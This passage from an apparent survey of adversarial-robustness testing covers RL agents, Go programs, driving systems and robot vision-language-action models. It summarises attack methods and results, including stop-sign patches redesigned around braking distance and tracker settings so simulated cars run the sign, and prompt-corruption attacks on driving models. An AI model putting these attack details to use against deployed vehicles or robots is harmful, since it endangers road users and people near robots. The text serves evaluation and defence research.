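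The selection process probably makes these victims look more robust than a typical victim trained the same way. Andam and colleagues discarded candidates that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the candidate that did best under attack. Testing that candidate against a fresh set of attackers would have been fairer. The returns are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a victim that fell over in one rollout in five could still score well.

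Testing takes far more computing time than training. The attackers for one victim took about 1,382 processor-hours, while training a victim took about two to three hours of clock time. PA-AD attackers used 935 of those processor-hours, about 0.7 each, compared with 0.4 for each Robust SARSA attacker.

### A bound from ordinary rollouts

Andam and colleagues also corrected the bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The factor in front of the largest change in action probabilities should be 2R_max/(1 − γ)², which raises it by about 1% when γ is 0.99. More usefully, their version replaces the maximum over all states with an average:

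$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{wc}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D(s)\big]$$

J is the expected return, π_wc is the victim's behaviour under the worst attack, and D(s) is the largest change a permitted perturbation can make to the action probabilities in state s. The average covers the states the victim visits without an attack and gives more weight to earlier states.

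Like the T²η bound from imitation learning, this bound needs only the states visited in clean rollouts, so researchers can calculate it from a recording if they can compute D(s), or an upper bound on it, at each state.

The bound is still very loose and still gives no information about deterministic policies with continuous actions, such as those that produced the returns in the table.

### Victims with a memory

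Many recent agents keep an internal state from one step to the next. A *world model* agent encodes each image, combines it with its memory of earlier images and actions, and chooses its next action from the result. It also learns to predict how this internal state will develop, and trains on those predictions. Dreamer is a well-known family of such agents.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or closing a window, and ten were control tasks such as walking, reaching and balancing a pole. The attacker knew the victim's weights and changed its images using FGSM or ten steps of PGD, with one of five objectives. This gave 80 agent-task combinations on which to compare the objectives.

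| Objective | What the attacker increases | Combinations in which it did the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | Change in the action probabilities | 12 |
| Policy entropy | Randomness of the choice of action | 28 |
| Value suppression | How bad the situation looks to the victim's value estimate | 32 |
| Latent drift | Change in the internal state | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | Disagreement between the state inferred from the image and the state predicted from memory | 4 |

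Testing only the most obvious objective, changing the victim's action, would have missed the most damaging attack in 68 of the 80 combinations. Value suppression makes the victim's situation look worse to the victim, whereas Robust SARSA tries to make the real situation worse. A Dreamer agent doesn't use its value estimate when it acts, so value suppression probably works because the agent's actions and value estimate depend on the same internal state.

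The score in these tests averages performance over a range of perturbation budgets, with a maximum of 1. On the control tasks, the agent R2-Dreamer scored 0.93 with no perturbation, 0.82 under random noise, and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks, so random noise explains only a small part of the loss. Another agent, Dreamer-Pro, succeeded in 97% of robot-arm trials without an attack but scored only 0.63 under random noise, so its low scores under attack partly reflect a general sensitivity to noise.

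The published averages include the random-noise result, which makes the agents look more robust than they are under attack. Excluding it lowers R2-Dreamer's average on the control tasks from 0.45 to 0.38. In all five attacks, each perturbation maximises its objective for the current frame only, so a trained adversary might lower the scores further.

### Early, late and occasional perturbations

Zhang and colleagues also varied which frames the attacker could change on four of the control tasks. The table gives scores for two of the agents, averaged over the five attacks, excluding the random-noise result.

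| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the rollout | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the rollout | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second half, although the number of frames was the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the victims' memory, in which early errors could persist after the attack stops. They approximate the effect of small perturbations δ_k on the action at step t by

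$$\Delta u_t \approx \sum_{k\le t} H_t\,\big(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\big)\,B_k\,\delta_k$$

B_k measures how the image at step k changes the internal state, each A measures how much of that change remains at the next step, and H_t measures how the internal state changes the action. The sum has the same form as in the scalar control example, but it holds the later images fixed apart from the attacker's changes. It therefore describes an open-loop test of the memory and leaves out how the victim's actions change its environment.

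Those changes alone could explain the result. If an early attack knocks over a pole, the victim loses reward until it gets the pole upright again, even if the attack doesn't affect its memory. A late attack leaves less time to lose reward. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent without a memory, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on memory.

The results for occasional attacks suggest that memory may account for the smaller part of the harm. When the attacker changed every fourth frame, the scores were close to those under random noise, so three clean frames seem to undo most of the effect of one bad frame. Recovery from hundreds of bad frames in a row could take longer. To measure memory's contribution directly, a researcher could stop the attack halfway, copy the state of the simulator, and continue twice, once with the victim's corrupted memory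 and once with a memory rebuilt from clean images of the same rollout. Any difference in return would come from the memory.

The attack by Lin and colleagues changed only about a quarter of the victim's frames but did nearly full damage, because it chose when to attack instead of following a fixed schedule. The weak effect of attacking every fourth frame, which was measured on different tasks, therefore doesn't show that a victim is safe from an attacker who can change only a quarter of its frames.

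### Attacks through an opponent's legal moves

In a two-player game, an attacker who controls the opponent can influence the victim by moving the opponent's body or pieces, which the victim already observes. The attacker doesn't need to change the victim's input directly. The rules of the game limit what the attacker can do, so this setting has no perturbation bound ε.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) trained adversarial opponents for simulated robots that wrestle, take and defend penalty kicks, or try to run past each other. Each opponent learned by trial and error to beat a victim whose weights stayed fixed. In the running game, the victim wins by crossing a line and the opponent wins by stopping it. The adversarial opponent stopped the victim in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained opponent. It never stood up but lay on the ground in odd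 positions, and the victim often fell over by itself.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the victim. This made the victim much harder for the adversarial opponent to beat, but it did worse against ordinary opponents. The result is good evidence that the attack worked through what the victim observed rather than by physically blocking it.

Those victims were competent but far from perfect, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main method was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo failed to detect the danger until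 it was too late. Human players learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

A test on positions from ordinary strong games would probably miss this weakness, because such games rarely contain these rings. The attacker has to build one over many moves, responding to KataGo each time. Once researchers know about the weakness, they can add positions with such rings to a fixed test or to the training data.

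*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three such defences for KataGo. They helped against some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most games. These attackers won 91% of games against a version that KataGo's developers had trained on positions built by hand to resemble the attack. They won 81% against a version trained in repeated rounds against new attackers, and 78% against a version with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A victim can therefore pass a fixed test made from earlier attacks and still lose to an attacker trained against the repaired version.

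### Attackers that no victim could withstand

A stronger attacker is not always a better test, because a perturbation that hides everything the victim needs to know at a critical moment will make even the best possible policy fail. A low return is then no evidence about the particular victim. On Hopper, none of the eight victims that Andam and colleagues tested kept more than 57% of its clean return under the strongest attack. One can't tell from these figures whether better training would help or whether the perturbation budget makes the task nearly impossible.

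The problem is more serious in training, where victims practise against attackers, because a victim has nothing to learn from if every action leads to failure. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. If there is another way round, the victim can learn from an attack near the bridge to avoid it. But when the bridge is the only way across, the attack must be weak enough there that the victim can still cross, although it can be stronger elsewhere.

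Their *reward-preserving* attacks adjust the strength to the situation. An attack ξ qualifies if, for each state and action,

$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{*}_{worst}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q^{*}_{clean}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{worst}(s,a)\big)$$

Each Q\* is the highest return that any policy could obtain under the attack ξ, under the worst permitted attack, or without an attack. If the highest return is 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, an α of 0.6 requires that some policy can still obtain at least 6 under ξ. The victim may score less, because it may not have found such a policy yet.

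The choice of α also affects how cautious the victim becomes. Ignoring small correction terms, the best policy switches to a safer action if the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary conditions. For α = 0.6, this ratio is 1.5, so a detour that loses 2 points in ordinary conditions is worthwhile if it gains more than 3 in the worst case. In a small grid world, a standard robust method produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal altogether, while the reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

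On larger tasks, nobody knows the best policy for each attack, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the victim instead. A network estimates the return this copy would get at each perturbation strength. The method tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one at which the estimated return is still high enough, then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit. The guarantee in the definition therefore becomes an approximation that depends on the copy and the estimates.

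The reward-preserving method was tested on HalfCheetah by continuing to train an existing victim. Victims trained at one fixed perturbation strength did well only near that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 earned higher returns at every strength tested and without an attack. The evidence comes from three training runs on one simulated robot, and the main comparison used the same value-guided attack in training and testing. A trained adversary might find weaknesses that this attack misses.

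The method resolves the objection for training, where an attack is meant to teach the victim something. It is less suitable for measuring risk, because a real attacker has no reason to leave the victim a way to succeed. The full-strength attack is still the relevant one for a risk test. Estimating the best return that any policy could achieve under that attack would show how much of the loss better training could prevent.

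## Testing on driving

In most driving software, a network's output passes through several other programs before it affects the car's motion, whereas in a game or a simulated robot the victim's action takes effect directly. A detector finds objects in each camera image, a tracker links the detections over time, a prediction module estimates where the objects will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An error in the detector may disappear at a later stage, or it may make the car run a stop sign. *End-to-end* systems replace most of these stages with one network, which turns sensor data into a path or into control signals.

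### Three levels of test

| Level | What the recording fixes | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| One network on recorded frames | Every input to the network | Share of frames with a missed object, or steering error |
| Full software on recorded drives | Every sensor reading and the movements of all road users | Distance between the planned path and the human driver's |
| Full software in a simulator that responds | Nothing | Collisions, traffic violations, share of the route completed |

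Running the full software on a recorded drive shows whether later stages correct a detector's mistake, but it is still an open-loop test.

The term "system-level" can mislead because papers use it differently. Sahu and colleagues apply it to tests of the full software on recorded data, while *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for tests in which the software controls a real or simulated car. *SoK* surveys 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems, most of them from 2017 to 2021, but bases its percentages on 63 entries, apparently because a paper that deals with several components counts more than once. Of these entries, 57 (90.5%) included a component-level test and 16 (25.4%) a system-level one, so 47 had only a component-level test.

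Of the papers attacking camera object detectors, the most studied target, 7.4% tested the whole driving system. Every attack paper in a comparable survey of drone security research tested the whole system, as did 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. Shen and colleagues attributed the difference to the price of a self-driving test vehicle, about $250,000, and the amount of engineering even a simulator needs before it can run attacks. They left out papers that changed digital images without explaining how an attacker could do so on a road, so the share of all driving research that tested the whole system was probably lower still.

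### Prediction error and driving quality

A network's prediction error on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well it drives, even without an attacker. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared networks' errors on recorded data with how well the same networks drove in simulation, and found that two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

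Two steering networks with the same average error can move a car off course by very different amounts. Suppose one network always turns the front wheels 1° too far left, while another alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right every 0.05 seconds. Both have an average absolute error of 1°. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second, the constant error moves the car about 1.2 metres sideways in two seconds if nothing corrects it, while the alternating error moves it about 3 centimetres.

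*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that steer a car. Large open-loop errors, measured on recorded data, always led to serious safety violations in the simulator. The simulator also revealed many violations that the recorded data had missed, so a small open-loop error was weak evidence that these networks were safe. Large errors may predict violations less reliably when a tracker and a planner stand between the network and the wheels.

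Two recent methods try to narrow the gap from opposite sides. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded drives and adds synthetic images of the same scene from nearby positions, headings and speeds. The test gives more weight to the synthetic images closest to where the planner would have taken the car, so it measures some recovery from errors without running a simulator step by step. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. That agreement is for ordinary driving, and an attack could push the car beyond the positions for which the testers had prepared images.

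Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, make a simulator's images look real so that they can test networks trained on real camera data. An image generator draws each view from the simulated positions of the road and the cars. The attacker controls another car instead of altering the images, much like the adversarial opponents in games.

Each test has two runs. In the first, the surrounding cars repeat a recorded stretch of traffic and the platform stores the victim's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 paths for the adversarial car, and the platform chooses the one with the highest score:

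$$\text{Score} = p\; c^{\,w_c}\, e^{-w_j J}, \qquad c = \gamma^{\,t_c-1}$$

Here p is the path's probability according to the prediction model, t_c is the time step at which it would hit the victim's stored path, J measures how jerky the motion is, γ is between 0 and 1, and the two weights w balance the terms. A plausible, smooth path that causes an early collision scores high. In the second run, the adversarial car follows this path while the victim is free to react. The attack is fixed and is designed with feedback from the first run.

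Two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, completed much less of their routes with the adversarial car than without it. The run without it is a useful baseline because it uses the same image generator, so flaws in the generated images affect both runs. But the models receive a new image only twice a second. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 8 metres between images, which leaves the models little chance to respond to a sudden manoeuvre.

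### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether well-known attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run the sign. The attacker covers part of the sign with a printed pattern meant to stop a camera's detector from finding the sign. Wang and colleagues chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors, plus a second attack on one of them, making five combinations of attack and detector.

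They printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine bands and measured the detection rate in each, using at least 400 frames per band. In the simulator, they randomly deleted detections of a stop sign to match the detection rate measured for the car's current distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from the driving software Baidu Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

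The cars drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each setting. A car committed a violation if it passed the stop line.

| Detector | Attack | Component success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence about the attack. Wang and colleagues used a differently trained version of the detector the attack was made for, and the pattern worked only beyond 40 metres.

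Even the 71.2% in the first row overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over the nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 detected neither the attacked sign nor the clean one beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. A comparison with the clean sign would have shown that the attack was weak, without the need for a simulator.

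The other attacks instead failed because they caused misses at the wrong distances. A car must detect a stop sign before it reaches its braking distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and deceleration b. At 30 mph and 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. The SIB attack often made YOLO v3 miss the sign at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake. Misses within the braking distance came too late to prevent the stop, because the car was already braking.

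### What a tracker does to missed frames

A tracker keeps an object's track after a single missed frame. With Baidu Apollo's settings, it starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability m, a given six-frame window contains only misses with probability m⁶, and a given four-frame window contains only detections with probability (1 − m)⁴.

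| Miss rate per frame | Six misses in a row | Four detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 0.00008% | 67% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 71.2% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.01% |
| 98% | 89% | 0.00002% |

The 9.6% in the first row is the SIB attack's miss rate between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph and 20 images per second, the car takes seven or eight images over that distance, so an existing track will almost certainly survive. An attack with a 98% miss rate would delete it in about 89% of six-frame windows.

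The right-hand column shows that it is easier for the attacker to prevent a track from starting than to delete one. At a miss rate of 50%, the attack rarely deletes a track, but it makes it hard for one to start. If the attack works from the greatest distance at which the detector can find the sign, it may never have to delete a track.

Ten misses in a row will delete a track, but ten misses spread over 20 frames may not. On a real road, glare or an awkward viewing angle would affect several successive frames, so long runs of misses are probably more common than the table suggests. The simulation could not reproduce this effect because it deleted each detection independently, at random, according to its distance. The figure of no violations may therefore be too favourable to the car, and it rests on only ten runs per setting.

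### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker computes the pattern. An attacker usually optimises it over many sign sizes, so that it works at many distances, and earlier attacks had treated every size in pixels as equally likely. A moving car does not see all sizes equally often. For a sign of width L at distance D, a camera with focal length f records a width of s = Lf/D. At constant speed v and with η images per second, the number of images per unit of size is

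$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

A sign therefore appears at twice the width in only a quarter as many images. The first change was to sample sign sizes in this proportion. The second was to keep only the distances that can affect the outcome, which lie between the braking distance and the greatest distance at which the detector normally finds the sign.

In the table, each arrow leads from the original attack to the version with both changes. The "critical range" is the range of distances that the second change keeps.

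| Attack and detector | Success at all distances | Success in critical range | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

The average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. Changing only the size distribution gave a rate of 20%, and changing only the distances gave 28%. Reaching 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required an extra term that smooths the pattern; without it, the car always stopped.

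The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower success rate over all distances than the original attack on YOLO v2 (62.3% against 71.2%), but it made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 mph. Average success over all distances is therefore a bad way to rank these attacks. Success in the critical range is a better measure but still not sufficient, because the same pattern caused violations in none of the trials at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and all of them at 35 mph. A faster car has to brake from further away, where the sign looks smaller and the attack works better.

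The table leaves out three combinations of detector and speed. Wang and colleagues say they kept only those in which the car never ran the clean sign, which implies that it sometimes did in the three they left out. In their earlier results, however, the car never ran the clean sign at any speed. The claim that the original attacks caused no violations is therefore most secure for the combinations in the table.

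### When the original attacks did work

Whether the original attacks failed also depended on the simulated car's settings. Wang and colleagues tested the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. On average, the original attack now caused violations in 18% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 98%.

The original attack caused violations only with gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, it caused none under any tracker setting. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop with gentle braking, compared with about 20 metres with hard braking, and the original attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres. This explains why gentle braking helped the attacker, but the formula would predict violations in nearly every run, whereas the actual rates under two of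 the tracker settings were 20% and 50%.

One tracker deleted a track only after 40 misses in a row, instead of five or six, but the redesigned attack still caused violations. Even at a miss rate of 98%, the chance that all 40 frames in a given window are misses is 45%. The attack probably succeeded by preventing the track from starting, which a longer deletion time does not protect against.

For pedestrians, the original attack was more dangerous. It used a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector, and it led to a collision in about 47% of runs. The redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. The original T-shirt's average collision rate rose with speed, from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The published comparison gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may be due to a weak detector.

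A component-level success rate can therefore greatly overstate the danger of some attacks, while reflecting the danger of others fairly well. To judge a particular attack, the tester needs the miss rate at each distance with and without the attack, the tracker's settings and the braking distance. In the SIB example, a short calculation using these and recorded data would have predicted that the car would stop, but the gentle-braking results show that such a calculation can be quite inaccurate.

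### Attacks that did more in the simulator

An open-loop test can also give a lower success rate than a closed-loop one. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacks Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two driving models from NVIDIA. Each receives camera images and a text prompt, writes a short explanation of what it should do, and predicts a path. The attacker can't see inside the model and may only alter the prompt's spelling, capitalisation and word order, without changing its intended meaning. Speech-to-text software could also introduce such errors by accident.

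| | Recorded scenes | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 195 scenes | 50 clips |
| Damaged prompts | Up to 100 per scene, stopping at the first success | One per step, chosen at random |
| Quantity measured | Average error of the predicted path | Error in the car's actual position |
| Success condition | Over 1 m worse than without the attack | Over 0.5 m worse than without the attack, for four steps in a row |
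| Success against Alpamayo1 | 33.6% | 72% |
| Success against Alpamayo1.5 | 11.5% | 48% |

The success condition uses *excess deviation*. A simulated car strays from the recorded human path even without an attack, so Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the clean run's error from the attacked run's error at each step t:

$$\Delta_t = D(o'_t,\,o^{\text{ref}}_t) - D(o^0_t,\,o^{\text{ref}}_t)$$

Here o′ is the position under attack, o⁰ is the position in the clean run, o^ref is the recorded position, and D is the distance between two positions. The attack succeeds if the average of Δ over some stretch of at least w consecutive steps exceeds a threshold. In the tests of different settings, Δ must exceed the threshold at every step of the stretch. Measuring over a stretch filters out momentary errors, while an average over the whole run could hide a short but dangerous swerve.

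If the clean car is 0.4 metres from the recorded path and the attacked car is 1 metre from it, the excess is 0.6 metres, which counts if it lasts. If the clean car is 2 metres off and the attacked car is 2.3 metres off, the excess is 0.3 metres, which is too small to count. The criterion can miss large effects because it ignores which side of the path each car is on. An attack that moves the car from 1 metre left of the path to 1 metre right of it produces an excess of zero.

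### Why 33.6% and 72% are not the same measurement

Part of the difference arises because the simulator's threshold is 0.5 metres, half that of the other test. Raising it to 1 metre to match lowers the attack's success rate against Alpamayo1 in the simulator from 72% to 58%. The rate is 44% at 2 metres and 32% at 3 metres. Requiring runs to meet the threshold for longer has a much smaller effect, as 68% still meet the 0.5-metre threshold for 11 steps in a row.

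Searching should make the attack more successful on recorded scenes, where the attacker can try 100 damaged prompts and needs only one success. In the simulator, the attacker has to use whatever random prompt comes next. If all recorded scenes were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 33.6% after 100 attempts would mean that each random prompt had about a 0.4% chance of success. Scenes probably differ, since successful searches took 18.6 attempts on average, not the 47 expected under equal vulnerability. Still, most random prompts did not shift the prediction for a recorded scene by a metre, whereas using random prompts at every step led to an error of that size in most simulated runs.

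Feedback is a likely reason, because earlier damaged prompts may already have pushed the car off course when the next one takes effect. The attack also has many steps at which to succeed in the simulator, but only one prediction per scene in the recorded test.

Ordinary variation between runs may be another reason, since two clean runs of the same clip can differ. Subtracting one of them does not remove this variation. The right control would run each clip twice with the clean prompt, treat the second run as an attack, and count how often it "succeeds". Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't report such a control, so it's unclear how much of the 72% is due to the damaged prompts.

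Attacks on the written explanation seemed to show the opposite pattern. A language model scored how much the explanation changed in four respects: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. Against Alpamayo1, the success rate for the explanation as a whole was 83.6% on recorded scenes. In the simulator, it was 48% to 62% in the main results, depending on which part of the explanation the attacker targeted. But the paper also tested different settings, and there the rate was 78% to 90% at the same default of four steps in a row, with 86% for the explanation as a whole. If the higher figures are right, feedback hardly changed the success rate.

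### Success without a crash

Damaging the explanation often had little effect on the path. Changes in the explanation and changes in the path were only weakly correlated, and on recorded scenes the predicted collision rate of Alpamayo1 was slightly lower after successful attacks on its explanation. A changed explanation is therefore not evidence that this model is driving dangerously.

Changes to the path were more serious, but most were still far from causing a crash. On recorded scenes, successful attacks on Alpamayo1's path raised its collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. In the simulator, attacks succeeded on 36 of the 50 clips (72%) and added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road without any attack, and some damaged prompts made it do so less often.

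The success rate also rose with the length of the prompt. On recorded scenes, attacks on Alpamayo1's path succeeded in 15.4% of cases with a prompt of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), 33.6% with the usual 29, and 53% with 51. Openly malicious instructions, correctly spelled, had almost no effect, and the predicted path was slightly more accurate with them. That comparison favours the damaged prompts, because the attacker tried up to 100 of them per scene.

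### Reading a closed-loop driving score

A closed-loop test measures what the car does, but its score can combine different kinds of failure. Sahu and colleagues tested the driving systems Transfuser and Interfuser in the CARLA simulator. Transfuser had a perfect driving score of 100 without an attack. The attacks affected only its cameras, not its laser scanner. One blurred the images, one altered them to make detectors find objects that aren't there, and one simulated electromagnetic interference with the camera.

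| Attack on Transfuser | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |

The two lowest scores came from opposite failures. With constant blur, the car covered 65% of its route, hit something 11 times and ran three red lights. With constant strong interference, it stopped after about 3 metres and so committed no infractions. A stationary car can be dangerous on a busy road, but the danger isn't the same as that of a car that keeps crashing.

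Each infraction multiplies the driving score by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, and one that runs three stop signs scores 51.2, so the list of infractions is a better basis for judging an attack than the score alone.

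Lane position was an even poorer guide. Without an attack, Transfuser averaged 0.23 metres from the centre of its lane. With blur at every fourth step, it averaged 0.13 metres but had three collisions. A recorded-drive test that measured distance from the correct path could miss such a failure, since a car can hit the vehicle ahead while centred in its lane.

Blur did more damage the more often it occurred, but the other attacks did not follow this pattern. Ghost objects with ε = 4 did far more damage at every fourth step than at every step, while strong interference made the car fail almost completely at every step and was harmless at every fourth. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. With only one score per setting on one route, chance explains the results equally well. For Interfuser, three of the 18 attacked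 runs scored higher than the clean run.

The most reliable result is that constant blur greatly lowered both systems' scores. Interfuser's score fell from 74.24 to 1.47 despite its safety controller, and it completed only 9% of the route. There is less evidence that occasional attacks can be disastrous, although blur at every 11th step coincided with two collisions for Transfuser. The Dreamer agents in the previous section nearly recovered their clean scores when the attacker changed only every sixth frame, but those changes were small, whereas this blur is easy to see.

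Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of the three attacks. The test was open-loop and used recorded images from a route that was not in the training data. The detector raised no false alarms on the 1,780 clean samples. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about one in 600, or roughly 120 an hour at 20 images per second. The test also did not establish what the car should do after an alarm. If the car is designed to stop, an attacker could stop it by triggering the detector.

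## Testing on robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into motor commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. For a typical arm, each command is seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, a frequent target of attacks, produces these numbers one at a time, much as a language model produces words, while other models produce several whole commands at once. The driving models that explain their decisions in words are similar to VLAs.

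An attacker can change the images, the instruction or both. An altered instruction affects the whole rollout because the model receives it again each time it computes commands, while an altered image affects only the commands computed from that image.

### The LIBERO tasks

Researchers have tested most attacks on these models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each.

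| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the object stands | Pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and place it on the plate |
| Object | Which object to move | Pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket |
| Goal | What to do in the same scene | Put the bowl on the stove |
| Long | Longer tasks with several steps | Put both the soup and the cream cheese in the basket |

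In each trial, the simulator sets out the objects and the arm, and the model controls the arm until the task is done or the time limit runs out. The trial succeeds if the objects end up in the required arrangement, so a robot that knocks over a bottle on the way can still succeed. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 50 trials of each task, or 500 per suite, and their policies succeeded in up to 98.2% of them.

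### Committing to several moves

Many of these models use action chunking, but some execute only part of the planned moves before reading the camera again. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings it used for nine models. OpenVLA plans and executes one move at a time. π0.5 plans ten and executes five, and SmolVLA plans 50 and executes ten.

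A model can't use feedback to correct its moves while a chunk is running. Suppose one altered image shifts every move in the chunk by the same distance e, and the arm stays wherever the commands put it. By the time the model next receives a clean image, the arm would be off by e with OpenVLA, 5e with π0.5 and 10e with SmolVLA. The model can often correct such an error later, but not if the gripper has already dropped a glass.

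Chunking also changes the effect of a timing budget. An attacker who may alter one frame in ten and knows when SmolVLA reads its camera can affect every move it makes. Against OpenVLA, the same budget affects only one move in ten, with nine clean readings in between. On the other hand, a test on a single recorded image is more informative for a model that uses chunks, because it shows the next ten commands exactly if the model has no randomness. At 30 commands per second, those ten commands cover a third of a second of closed-loop behaviour.

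Reading the camera more often helps less if the attacker has altered the instruction. A new image lets the model correct the arm's position, but the model still combines that image with the altered words.

### Three goals and their scores

| Attacker's goal | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Make the task fail | Drop in success among trials that succeed without an attack |
| Freeze or slow the robot | Time without movement, or extra time in trials that still succeed |
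| Make the robot do a different task | Share of trials that end in the attacker's chosen arrangement and not the original one |

A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these goals, because it counts a frozen arm, a flailing arm and an arm that puts the bowl in the wrong place all as failures.

### Making the task fail

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO. They changed its images and instructions in many ways, some of which required access to the model's weights.

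| Change | Needs the weights | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch on the robot's arm | Yes | 100% |
| Optimised patch among the objects | Yes | 75.4% |
| Words replaced with the help of gradients | Yes | 79.2% |
| Random code added to the instruction | No | 82.3% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | No | 84.9% |
| Gaussian noise | No | 48.5% |

Attacks that changed the image and the instruction together, to stop the model from matching words to image regions, caused failure rates of 96% to 100%.

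Scattered pixels, which required no knowledge of the model, caused more failures than either the gradient-based change of words or the patch among the objects. The table therefore shows that OpenVLA is fragile, but provides little evidence that optimisation made the attacks more effective. The patch on the arm caused more failures than any noise, but a random pattern of the same size in the same place would be a fairer comparison.

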